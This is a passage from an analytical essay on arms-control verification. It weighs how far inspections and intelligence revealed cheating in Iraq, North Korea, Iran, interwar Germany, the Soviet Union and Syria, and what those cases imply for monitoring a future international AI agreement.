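This before-and-after comparison exaggerates how much the inspections added. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had relied too heavily on UN information and had not developed enough sources of their own to replace it, according to the conclusion reproduced on OnTheIssues, a website on American politics. Without inspections in the 1990s, the CIA might have tried harder to recruit spies. An agreement can therefore weaken the intelligence a state will depend on if the agreement ends. The damage in Iraq was avoidable, since the committee blamed a risk-averse culture rather than a lack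 of money or willing officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

American estimates were still right in December 2000, when analysts saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear program. Three months later they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its program. They judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

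Under Bayes' rule, the tubes were weak evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its centrifuges, because Iraq had a reason to buy them either way. They had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts focused on whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge and dismissed the rockets as a cover story. They gave too little weight to the 1996 declaration, which had supplied the best clue.

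Many analysts also misread the lack of evidence. Finding nothing through a weak source should slightly reduce suspicion, but they took it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. Silberman and Robb found that in 12 years the agencies had not produced a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his banned weapons.

IAEA inspectors returned in November 2002. They could examine the tubes and rockets and interview the engineers, and they concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. They also obtained documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The CIA had not tried to authenticate these before the war, but the IAEA established within weeks that they were forged. On March 7, 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of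 a revived nuclear program.

The inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons had a less clear result. Hans Blix, who led them, later said they had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. But Iraq couldn't account for all its old stocks, and Blix did not declare it free of them. Silberman and Robb say that most inspectors had also believed Saddam still had banned weapons. It was easier for inspectors to show that a suspected factory was not making weapons than to prove that Iraq had destroyed old stocks years before.

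Saddam's behavior misled almost everyone. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he obstructed inspectors even when he had nothing to hide, because he feared that effective inspections would show Iran how weak Iraq was. He told his senior commanders only in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and they were surprised. Obstruction was therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seemed. Inspectors also could not observe his long-term intentions. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons programs.

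The inspectors' more accurate information did not prevent the war. The United States invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. Vice President Dick Cheney had dismissed his conclusion on television, pointing to the agency's failures before 1991.

Investigators disagree about how much politics affected the intelligence itself. Silberman and Robb found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had begun to influence the analysts.

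### How North Korea's declaration became evidence

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb requires. It said it had done this only once, in March 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States had monitored the site by satellite for years but couldn't tell from this how often the separation plant had run.

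IAEA inspectors found out by wiping surfaces inside the plant and analyzing the dust. Plutonium contains a small amount of the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes nearly all the americium, which then starts to build up again. The ratio of the two isotopes therefore works as a clock. After *t* years, it is approximately:

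americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in March 1990, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in samples from the summer of 1992 should have been about 12%. The ratio would have been about 17% for plutonium separated a year earlier and about 6% for plutonium separated a year later. The inspectors found plutonium of several ages, which indicated that the plant had also run in 1989 and 1991.

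The waste provided a second test. Plutonium that spends longer in a reactor contains more of the isotope plutonium-240. Separated plutonium and the waste left over from separating it come from the same fuel, so they should contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes. North Korea's plutonium and waste didn't match, so the country had to have undeclared plutonium, undeclared waste or both.

North Korea had declared that the plant ran once, so each extra date found in the samples was evidence that the declaration was false. Without the declaration, the samples would have shown only that the plant had run several times, which the treaty did not forbid.

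Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had made. Testing the rest of the waste could have narrowed the estimate, and American satellite images suggested that it was at two undeclared waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to disguise. Inspectors visited a building at one of the sites in September 1992 and saw only one story, but older satellite images had shown a lower floor before workers covered it with earth.

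In February 1993 the United States showed the images to the IAEA's governing board in a closed meeting, and the agency demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, but in the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had run. The inspections had quickly shown that the declaration was false, but nobody could establish how serious the violation was. American intelligence estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and inspectors never got the evidence to check this.

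### Fordow

Intelligence agencies found Iran's second enrichment plant before inspectors knew it existed. On September 25, 2009, Barack Obama announced, alongside the leaders of France and Britain, that Iran had been building a secret plant near the city of Qom for several years. The three governments had given the IAEA detailed evidence the day before, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Iran had sent the agency a short letter about the plant that week. American officials said it did so because it had learned that the plant had been discovered, as Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

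The IAEA (2009) reported that inspectors visited the plant, called Fordow, on October 26 and 27. World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration* reports that they had access to every area and confirmed that it was a centrifuge plant, with room for up to 3,000 machines and no nuclear material yet inside. American intelligence had also estimated about 3,000 centrifuges. Other countries could accept the inspectors' finding without trusting the three governments that had made the accusation.

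Inspectors could also test Iran's account of the plant's history. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007. The date mattered because Iran had announced in March 2007 that it would no longer tell the IAEA about new facilities as soon as it decided to build them. But satellite images showed work at the site in 2002 and 2004, and steady construction from 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The images did not show the tunnels' original purpose, so they did not establish when Iran had decided to build an enrichment plant there.

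Inspections at Natanz, Iran's declared enrichment plant, may have led Iran to build a secret second plant at Fordow. American officials told reporters that inspectors would easily have noticed an attempt to make weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, so Iran probably wanted another place to do it. Building the second plant took years, which gave intelligence agencies more time to find it. Monitoring a declared site can therefore help expose cheating elsewhere, even if inspectors never find the hidden site themselves.

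### Iran's measured stockpile

The nuclear agreement that Iran and six world powers reached in 2015 gave inspectors much more data. Instruments in the pipes at Natanz continuously measured the uranium's enrichment level. Inspectors also monitored the supply of raw uranium and the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. A secret plant would have needed both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to evade several checks as well as hide the building.

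The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to its centrifuge workshops and undeclared locations. The agency could still inspect the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but it was losing what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what exists and where.

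A gap in the inspectors' record is hard to fill. Suppose inspectors know that a country has 5,000 centrifuges and that its workshops can make up to 200 a month. If the inspectors lose access for a year, the country could have between 5,000 and 7,400 by the end of it. If it then lets them count 5,000, they still won't know whether it has hidden up to 2,400 more.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* cites an IAEA yardstick by which this uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. A year after the attacks, the agency could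 not provide any information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

Bomb damage explains only part of this loss. Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared, the IAEA confirmed that 13 were unaffected by the June 2025 attacks. In the months before the agency's June 2026 report, its inspectors had access only to the three facilities at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. A second round of American and Israeli attacks, which began on February 28, 2026, stopped inspections again. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said a new deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). As of November 19, Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses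 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The IAEA has turned to commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels and measure the uranium, but Iran did not agree.

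The agency knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If inspectors never get to check a declaration, even a facility's location can remain uncertain.

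American and Israeli intelligence agencies may know much more than the IAEA has reported, so the public record can't show how much information the two governments have lost. But in November the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in pressing Iran to let inspectors return. This suggests that American intelligence agencies don't know where all the uranium is, although Washington may also want inspections for legal and diplomatic reasons.

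In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while the threat of attack continued. Information about where uranium is stored helps inspectors account for it, but could also help an enemy choose targets. The attacks destroyed enrichment plants, but they also gave Iran a reason to refuse inspections, which made it harder to learn what remained of the program.

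### What intelligence agencies hold back

In all three countries, intelligence helped inspectors decide where to look, and inspectors provided evidence that intelligence agencies could not collect on their own. This exchange depends on agencies being willing to share secrets. After learning about the site at Fordow, American intelligence agencies waited several years to tell the IAEA, partly because they did not have high confidence that the site was for enrichment until 2009. Crail recounts that, according to officials who spoke to reporters, the United States even then planned to wait and reveal the plant early in talks with Iran.

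The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examine this reluctance in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A government that reveals another state's violation may also reveal how it found out. The violator can then arrest the spy, encrypt the messages or hide the building from satellites. The informed government may decide that protecting the source matters more than exposing the violation, and say nothing.

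Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can ease the problem if it can keep secrets. A government can give it the evidence privately, and the organization can investigate without publishing all of it. Using data on nuclear programs and on intelligence given to the IAEA, they find that states shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The discovery of Iraq's program also changed how governments and inspectors behaved in those years, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of better secrecy.

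Secrecy also has the disadvantage, as Carnegie and Carson point out, of giving influence to the states with the best intelligence, because they choose which violations to report. Secrecy also makes the evidence harder for other countries to judge. From 2005, Western agencies gave the IAEA information about alleged Iranian research on nuclear warheads. The IAEA found it generally consistent but had limited ability to authenticate it. ElBaradei had good reason to be careful after the forged documents about Niger. He said that if the material was genuine, there was a high probability that Iran had worked on weapons, and added that he would underline the "if" three times.

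Inspectors can test a tip about a place more easily than a document about past research. In 2018 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret store of nuclear material. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after Iran had removed the contents, and still found particles of processed uranium, a result that did not depend on trusting Israel's sources.

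### Why AI inspectors might do worse

The uranium dust at Turquzabad shows the main reason for caution in applying these cases to AI. Nuclear material leaves particles that can survive a cleanup, and the isotopes in them can show when and how someone processed it. AI chips that have been used for a forbidden training run look the same as chips that haven't. Inspectors could look for other evidence, such as computer logs, but an operator can delete or falsify logs unless they were secured in advance under the agreement.

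Three countries are a small sample, and all were already under suspicion. Iraq is the only one where investigators later searched the whole country. In North Korea and Iran, outsiders still don't know everything that inspectors and intelligence agencies missed.

Iraq's inspections were also unusual because the Security Council imposed them after a military defeat. Neither the United States nor China would give foreign inspectors the right to go anywhere and destroy what they found. The 2015 agreement with Iran is a closer precedent for an AI agreement, since Iran accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors had the full access the agreement promised for only about five years, from January 2016 to February 2021.

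## Violations committed under agreements

Imperfect agreements might give cheaters cover in four ways. An agreement may give a rival legal access to technology with both permitted and forbidden uses, or permit an activity that can disguise a forbidden one. Clean inspections at declared sites may create false confidence about the rest of the country. Leaders who have signed an agreement, or hope to sign another, may be reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking it. Checking the agreement may also take analysts and satellites away from work that would have found more.

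A violation committed under a treaty doesn't by itself show that the treaty provided cover, because governments also hide weapons programs that no treaty forbids. The treaty provided cover only if it made the program harder to discover or made other governments less likely to respond. Testing this requires finding out what other governments knew, when and from whom they learned it, what they did about it, and what they would probably have known without the treaty.

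### The case against agreements with hostile states

The strategist Colin Gray (1992) made the broadest case in *House of Cards*, arguing that arms control has never worked and never can because it ignores politics. He reasoned that countries on good terms hardly need to limit each other's weapons, while hostile ones won't accept limits that matter. The book's jacket, borrowing from the columnist George Will, calls agreements between hostile states "either impossible or unimportant". In Gray's account, the interwar naval treaties and later nuclear treaties reflected relations at the time and did not change them. The view still has followers in Washington. In an article that reuses Gray's subtitle, *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg (2025) calls it naive to expect agreements to reduce international tensions.

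Gray's thesis suggests that agreements do little good, but doesn't explain why they would do harm. Dodge (2026) gives a reason in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. In her account, a dictatorship ignores a treaty when it becomes inconvenient, while a democracy's courts, legislature and press hold it to the text. The democracy's leaders have also told voters that the treaty makes them safer. To announce a violation, they would have to admit they were wrong and probably ask for more military spending. They therefore wait until the evidence is overwhelming, and the violator takes advantage of the delay.

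In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think China wants an AI agreement because it expects to cheat while American law makes American companies obey, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. They also doubt that inspectors could see much, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

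Their precedent for legal access is Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. They say some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. In the best-known example, India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use, without requiring inspections.

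Dodge and Hochberg also write that treaties limited America's ability to learn about the weapons they covered. This sounds like a claim that treaties damaged intelligence, which would be direct evidence of a negative information gain. Dodge's own longer study points to a different meaning. Her example there is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, under which the United States cut back its work on missile defense while the Soviet Union continued. Americans learned less about such systems because they were building fewer of them. That is a cost of restraint, and it doesn't show that Washington knew less about Soviet weapons. (There may be an indirect effect, as analysts can overlook a technique that their own country has abandoned, which happened with Iraq's electromagnets.)

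Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools. But these controls also depend on imperfect monitoring, as their own evidence shows. Singapore has charged three men with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted chips were going, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that a missed smuggler does less harm than a missed treaty violation, because export controls don't slow America's own program.

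### Detection without a response

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators worried too much about detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it would gain from a violation. He published the article "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

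*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) describes Iklé's doubts about how countries would respond to a detected violation. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might have other policies it didn't want to jeopardize. *Restorative* military measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, while *punitive* measures go further, for instance by starting a buildup that leaves the violator worse off than before. Iklé wrote that a violator who expects only restorative measures can tell itself "heads you lose, tails we're even", since being caught would leave it no worse off militarily than before the agreement.

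In the inspection game, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on how much the response hurts the violator. Suppose a successful violation is worth 10 units to a rival. If the response only puts the rival back where it would have been had it complied, it loses nothing by trying, so detection must be certain to remove the temptation. If detection leaves it 2 units worse off than compliance would have, the required chance is 83%, compared with 25% for the 30-unit penalty in the earlier example. Imperfect monitoring can therefore deter cheating only if the injured country is willing to do more than restore the old balance. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because that country must spend more on defense and also risk a faster arms race.

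Governments often find it unattractive to discover a violation. Hudson Institute's *A Wary Diplomat's Guide to Arms Control Pitfalls* observes that doing so can force painful decisions, such as whether to leave the treaty. Under a proposal for AI agreements in War on the Rocks, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Dodge wants Congress to demand something similar before it approves any treaty, though she concedes that one administration can't bind the next.

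Roberts thinks Iklé was too pessimistic about international institutions. The treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gave governments a common basis for acting against Iraq after 1991, and Roberts considers them essential to their willingness to impose harsh terms. However, Iraq had also just lost a war and could not refuse those terms. Roberts notes that countries far from a violator tend to lose interest. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's.

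### Five histories of cheating

The table lists Germany's army and navy separately because the Allies monitored them differently in the periods that matter here.

| Violation | Monitoring under the agreement | How other governments found out | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| German army and air force, 1920s | Inspectors with wide access, until 1927 | Inspectors and the press | Allies withdrew the inspectors |
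| German warships, 1930s | Tonnages declared by Germany | British intelligence, but the Admiralty rejected its estimates | None before the war |
| Soviet biological weapons | None | An outbreak in 1979 and a defector in 1989 | Private pressure, then limited visits |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | National technical means | A satellite, in 1983 | Protests until Moscow agreed to dismantle it in 1989 |
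| Russian 9M729 missile | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence alone | Intelligence, by 2013 | Talks, then American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Inspectors found gaps from 2014 and weapons in 2026 | Suspension of some treaty rights in 2021 |

### Germany between the wars

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Dodge says that for the first several years Allied inspectors had almost unlimited access to the country. German officers often obstructed the inspectors, who still found hidden weapons and reported in 1925 that Germany had not disarmed as required.

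The Allies did little with this information. They wanted better relations with Germany, signed the Locarno treaties with it that year, and withdrew the last inspectors in early 1927. Dodge quotes Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and disarmament campaigner, who wrote that the inspection system did not fail but "was never enforced" after 1925. Dodge and Hochberg also say the other governments knew about the violations.

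From the mid-1920s the German army trained pilots, and later tank crews, at secret schools in the Soviet Union, where the Allied inspectors enforcing the Treaty of Versailles had no right to go. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of this military cooperation in December 1926. But without the treaty the Allies would have had no inspectors in Germany, and would probably have known less about the German army in the early 1920s. Versailles is good evidence that governments can be reluctant to accuse a violator and act against it, although the treaty was only one reason for the Allies' reluctance. Many people in Britain had come to think its terms were unfair, and few wanted another war to enforce them.

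The battleship *Bismarck* is better evidence for the critics. Germany announced its displacement as 35,000 tons, the limit in the naval treaties of the time, but it was actually 41,700 tons, 19% more. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* exceeded its limit by a larger percentage, at 14,475 tons instead of 10,000, according to Dodge, who cites the historian Barton Whaley. No inspectors visited German shipyards. British intelligence produced higher estimates for the *Bismarck*, but the Admiralty rejected them. Thomas Phillips, the Admiralty's director of plans, had helped to negotiate the 1935 naval agreement with Germany, and wrote that Britain's main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The British began to realize their mistake when they questioned survivors after sinking the ship in May 1941, and accepted its full extent only 17 months later, when the Soviet navy passed on its own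 estimate.

Without the agreement, the Admiralty would have had no declared tonnage to believe over its own intelligence. It might have made the same mistake by trusting a German press release, but the agreement gave the false number official standing and gave at least one senior officer a personal stake in it. The agreement therefore probably left the Admiralty worse informed. Coe and Vaynman count large warships among the weapons that spies could monitor without inspections. Spies could count battleships, but it was harder to get the Admiralty to believe an estimate of their weight.

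### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines. The convention permits work with dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, so a laboratory growing anthrax could claim to be working on a vaccine.

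Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but had little proof. In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory, and the US government asked for an explanation the following year. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some American scientists found plausible. Intelligence agencies had missed most of the program for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed its scale.

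In 1990, British and American leaders raised the violation privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and kept it out of the news, partly because a public accusation could have weakened him while they were negotiating over Germany and several other arms treaties. But the convention gave them grounds to demand access, and in January 1991 a British and American team visited four Soviet sites. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Britain, Russia and the United States then set up what Roberts calls a trilateral process to bring Russia into full compliance. It led to more visits, though Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

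This case is weak evidence against imperfect monitoring, because the convention had no monitoring. Without the convention, Western governments would have known about as much from the same outbreak and the same defector. The case does show the danger of a ban that relies on promises, and an AI agreement without declarations or inspections would carry the same risk.

The lack of inspections also misled the Soviet side. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States also had a secret program. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. Inspections in the 1970s might not have stopped the Soviet program, but they would have removed one justification its scientists gave themselves for working on it.

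### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required each side to build new large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior might also guide interceptors for a national missile defense. In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border.

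Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. This excuse was not very convincing, because the radar closely resembled known early-warning radars. Dodge says the United States found a violation in 1985, two years after discovering the radar, and treats the delay as typical. But Ronald Reagan had told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. Making that accusation within about six months of the discovery doesn't suggest much reluctance, though Reagan had long been critical of arms control and a different president might have been slower.

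Getting rid of the radar took longer. The Soviet Union stopped building it in 1987, and it never went into operation. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to take it down. Dodge attributes these decisions to political change in Moscow and gives little credit to American pressure. Gorbachev's reforms clearly mattered, but the United States had also said that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, which gave a Soviet leader who wanted that treaty a good reason to give way.

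The ABM Treaty made the radar's purpose less important, because an early-warning radar in that location was illegal whatever the Soviet Union intended to do with it. The United States could therefore demand its removal. Without the treaty, the satellite would have taken the same photograph, and analysts would have argued about what the radar was for.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified, and from then on each side relied on its own intelligence.

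Russia exploited one of the treaty's exemptions. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to have any range and to be tested from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Of the five histories, this is the clearest example of a country using an agreement's own rules to disguise a violation.

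The tests began in the late 2000s. American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. According to Dodge, the public accusation followed at least a year of private meetings, and the United States took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission. It repeated the charge every year until 2018, by which time Russia had expanded the program. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

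Reluctance probably accounts for some of this delay, since the Obama administration hoped to save the treaty. Analysts also needed time to connect two sets of tests that Russia had designed to look unrelated, and the United States had to persuade its allies. Roberts had written years earlier that many friendly governments had regarded American evidence of violations as unreliable since the 1980s, when the Reagan administration failed to convince other countries that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins known as "yellow rain". He added that doubting the evidence was also more convenient than acting on it. But in December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty. They could do so because the treaty specified a range, which gave 29 governments a common definition of the violation.

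American sensors would probably have detected Russia's tests of the 9M729 missile without the INF Treaty, but without the treaty's 500 km threshold nobody would have had a reason to care whether a missile flew 480 km or 520 km. More inspections might not have helped expose the violation, because inspectors before 2001 had concentrated on declared missile bases and the factory at Votkinsk, and a different company developed the 9M729.

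### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under a US–Russian deal that replaced the air strikes Barack Obama had threatened. According to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, Bashar al-Assad's government declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals in 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed.

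Inspectors knew early on that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. By 2021 their discoveries had led Syria to amend it 17 times, with 20 issues still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). But the inspectors did not have the weapons themselves. Abdulghany writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that they had long suspected fraud but had no material proof.

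The OPCW had certified only the destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria declared, but Al-Bab describes claims on social media that Syria had none left. In January 2017 Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said that Syria had "verifiably" given up its stockpile, although James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in February 2016 that Syria had not declared its whole program. Less than three months after Rice's statement, Assad's air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

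Rice mistakenly treated evidence that a declaration was correct as evidence that it was complete. A government that is hiding weapons can open its declared sites to inspectors as readily as an honest one. If a clean result at those sites is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule it should not change suspicions about the rest of the country.

Inspectors found the hidden weapons after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's UN representative, quoted in UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), said the new government had helped the OPCW make 32 visits and given it more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the program, in addition to 26 declared ones. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Abdulghany puts the number at more than 70 and says they were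 found with ingredients for sarin. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. So Syria had used undeclared weapons more than three years after promising to give up all its chemical weapons.

By September Syria had also declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical for making nerve agents that inspectors had not known about, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's head said on November 24 that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The search continues. Even a cooperative government can lose track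 of items, and Syria is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

Critics reasonably argue that the agreement protected Assad, since he avoided air strikes in 2013 by signing it and kept part of his arsenal. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks, not the false declaration. Members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights only in April 2021. But Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which air strikes could not have destroyed safely, and other governments learned more from the gaps that inspectors found than they would have from intelligence alone. The findings didn't persuade Russia, whose delegate at the UN in June 2026 urged members to examine them in a "depoliticised manner" and said that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

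### How well the four mechanisms hold up

Reluctance to accuse has the most support. It appears in Britain's treatment of German warships, in the secrecy about the Soviet biological program and probably in the slow response to the 9M729 missile. But governments often kept quiet to protect something other than the broken treaty. In 1990 Western leaders were protecting Gorbachev, and they might have kept quiet even without the Biological Weapons Convention. Some governments under a treaty do accuse the other side. Reagan quickly accused the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, and the State Department complained about New START every year. Without a treaty, a government has no violation to announce, and intelligence agencies may say nothing in order to protect their sources.

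The evidence that legal access helps violators is more specific. Russia used the INF Treaty's rule on tests, and Biopreparat used the biological convention's permission for peaceful research. How far this applies to AI depends on the agreement's terms. An agreement that only required countries to report large training runs would not give China any chips it couldn't already get. Dodge and Hochberg's comparison with Atoms for Peace would fit much better if an agreement also shared technology or relaxed export controls. They point out that China's proposals for AI governance include technology sharing.

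The *Bismarck* is the one strong example of false reassurance, because the officials responsible for judging the evidence believed a false declaration. In Syria, politicians and members of the public were too confident, but the inspectors and American intelligence were not. This suggests that inspectors can guard against false reassurance by stating publicly what they have not been able to check, as the OPCW did for years.

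The claim that treaty work diverts intelligence resources from detecting violations rests mostly on assertion. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee, complained in the early 1980s that legalistic arguments over Soviet violations distracted people from the state of America's own forces, but this concerns political attention rather than the work of intelligence agencies. The nearest example of diversion is Iraq, where American agencies relied on UN inspectors and failed to develop enough sources of their own. None of the five histories here includes a known case where treaty work took analysts or satellites away from something that would have exposed the cheating, and New START's notifications helped analysts aim their satellites better. The records that could settle the matter, such as agency budgets and satellite schedules, are mostly secret.

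### The violations nobody found

All these judgments depend on violations that were discovered. The full extent of the *Bismarck* deception came out through a war, the Soviet biological program through a defector, and Syria's hidden weapons through the fall of a government. A violator that stays in power, avoids wars and keeps its scientists loyal may never be caught. If only one secret program in four were discovered, there would be three unknown cases for every known one. False reassurance may have worked best in some of those unknown cases.

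The sample is also biased against agreements. Historians write more about broken treaties than about years of routine compliance or minor disputes that governments settled in private. And a secret weapons program counts as a violation only if a treaty forbids it, so lists of violations leave out intelligence failures where no agreement applied. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. In May 1998 American agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests, even though their satellites were watching the site. Neither country was breaking an agreement, so neither surprise appears in histories of treaty violations such as Dodge's.

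## What can be seen of an AI program without an agreement

The no-agreement baseline for AI includes both public and secret evidence. Researchers outside government have measured some of what the public evidence shows, using commercial satellite images, company reports and released models. Intelligence agencies can use the same material, so these measurements set a minimum for the baseline. Agencies also have better satellites, intercepts, informers and hackers, but how much these add is secret. Anyone who compares an agreement with the public evidence alone will therefore tend to overestimate how much information the agreement adds.

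### A Huawei data center measured from orbit

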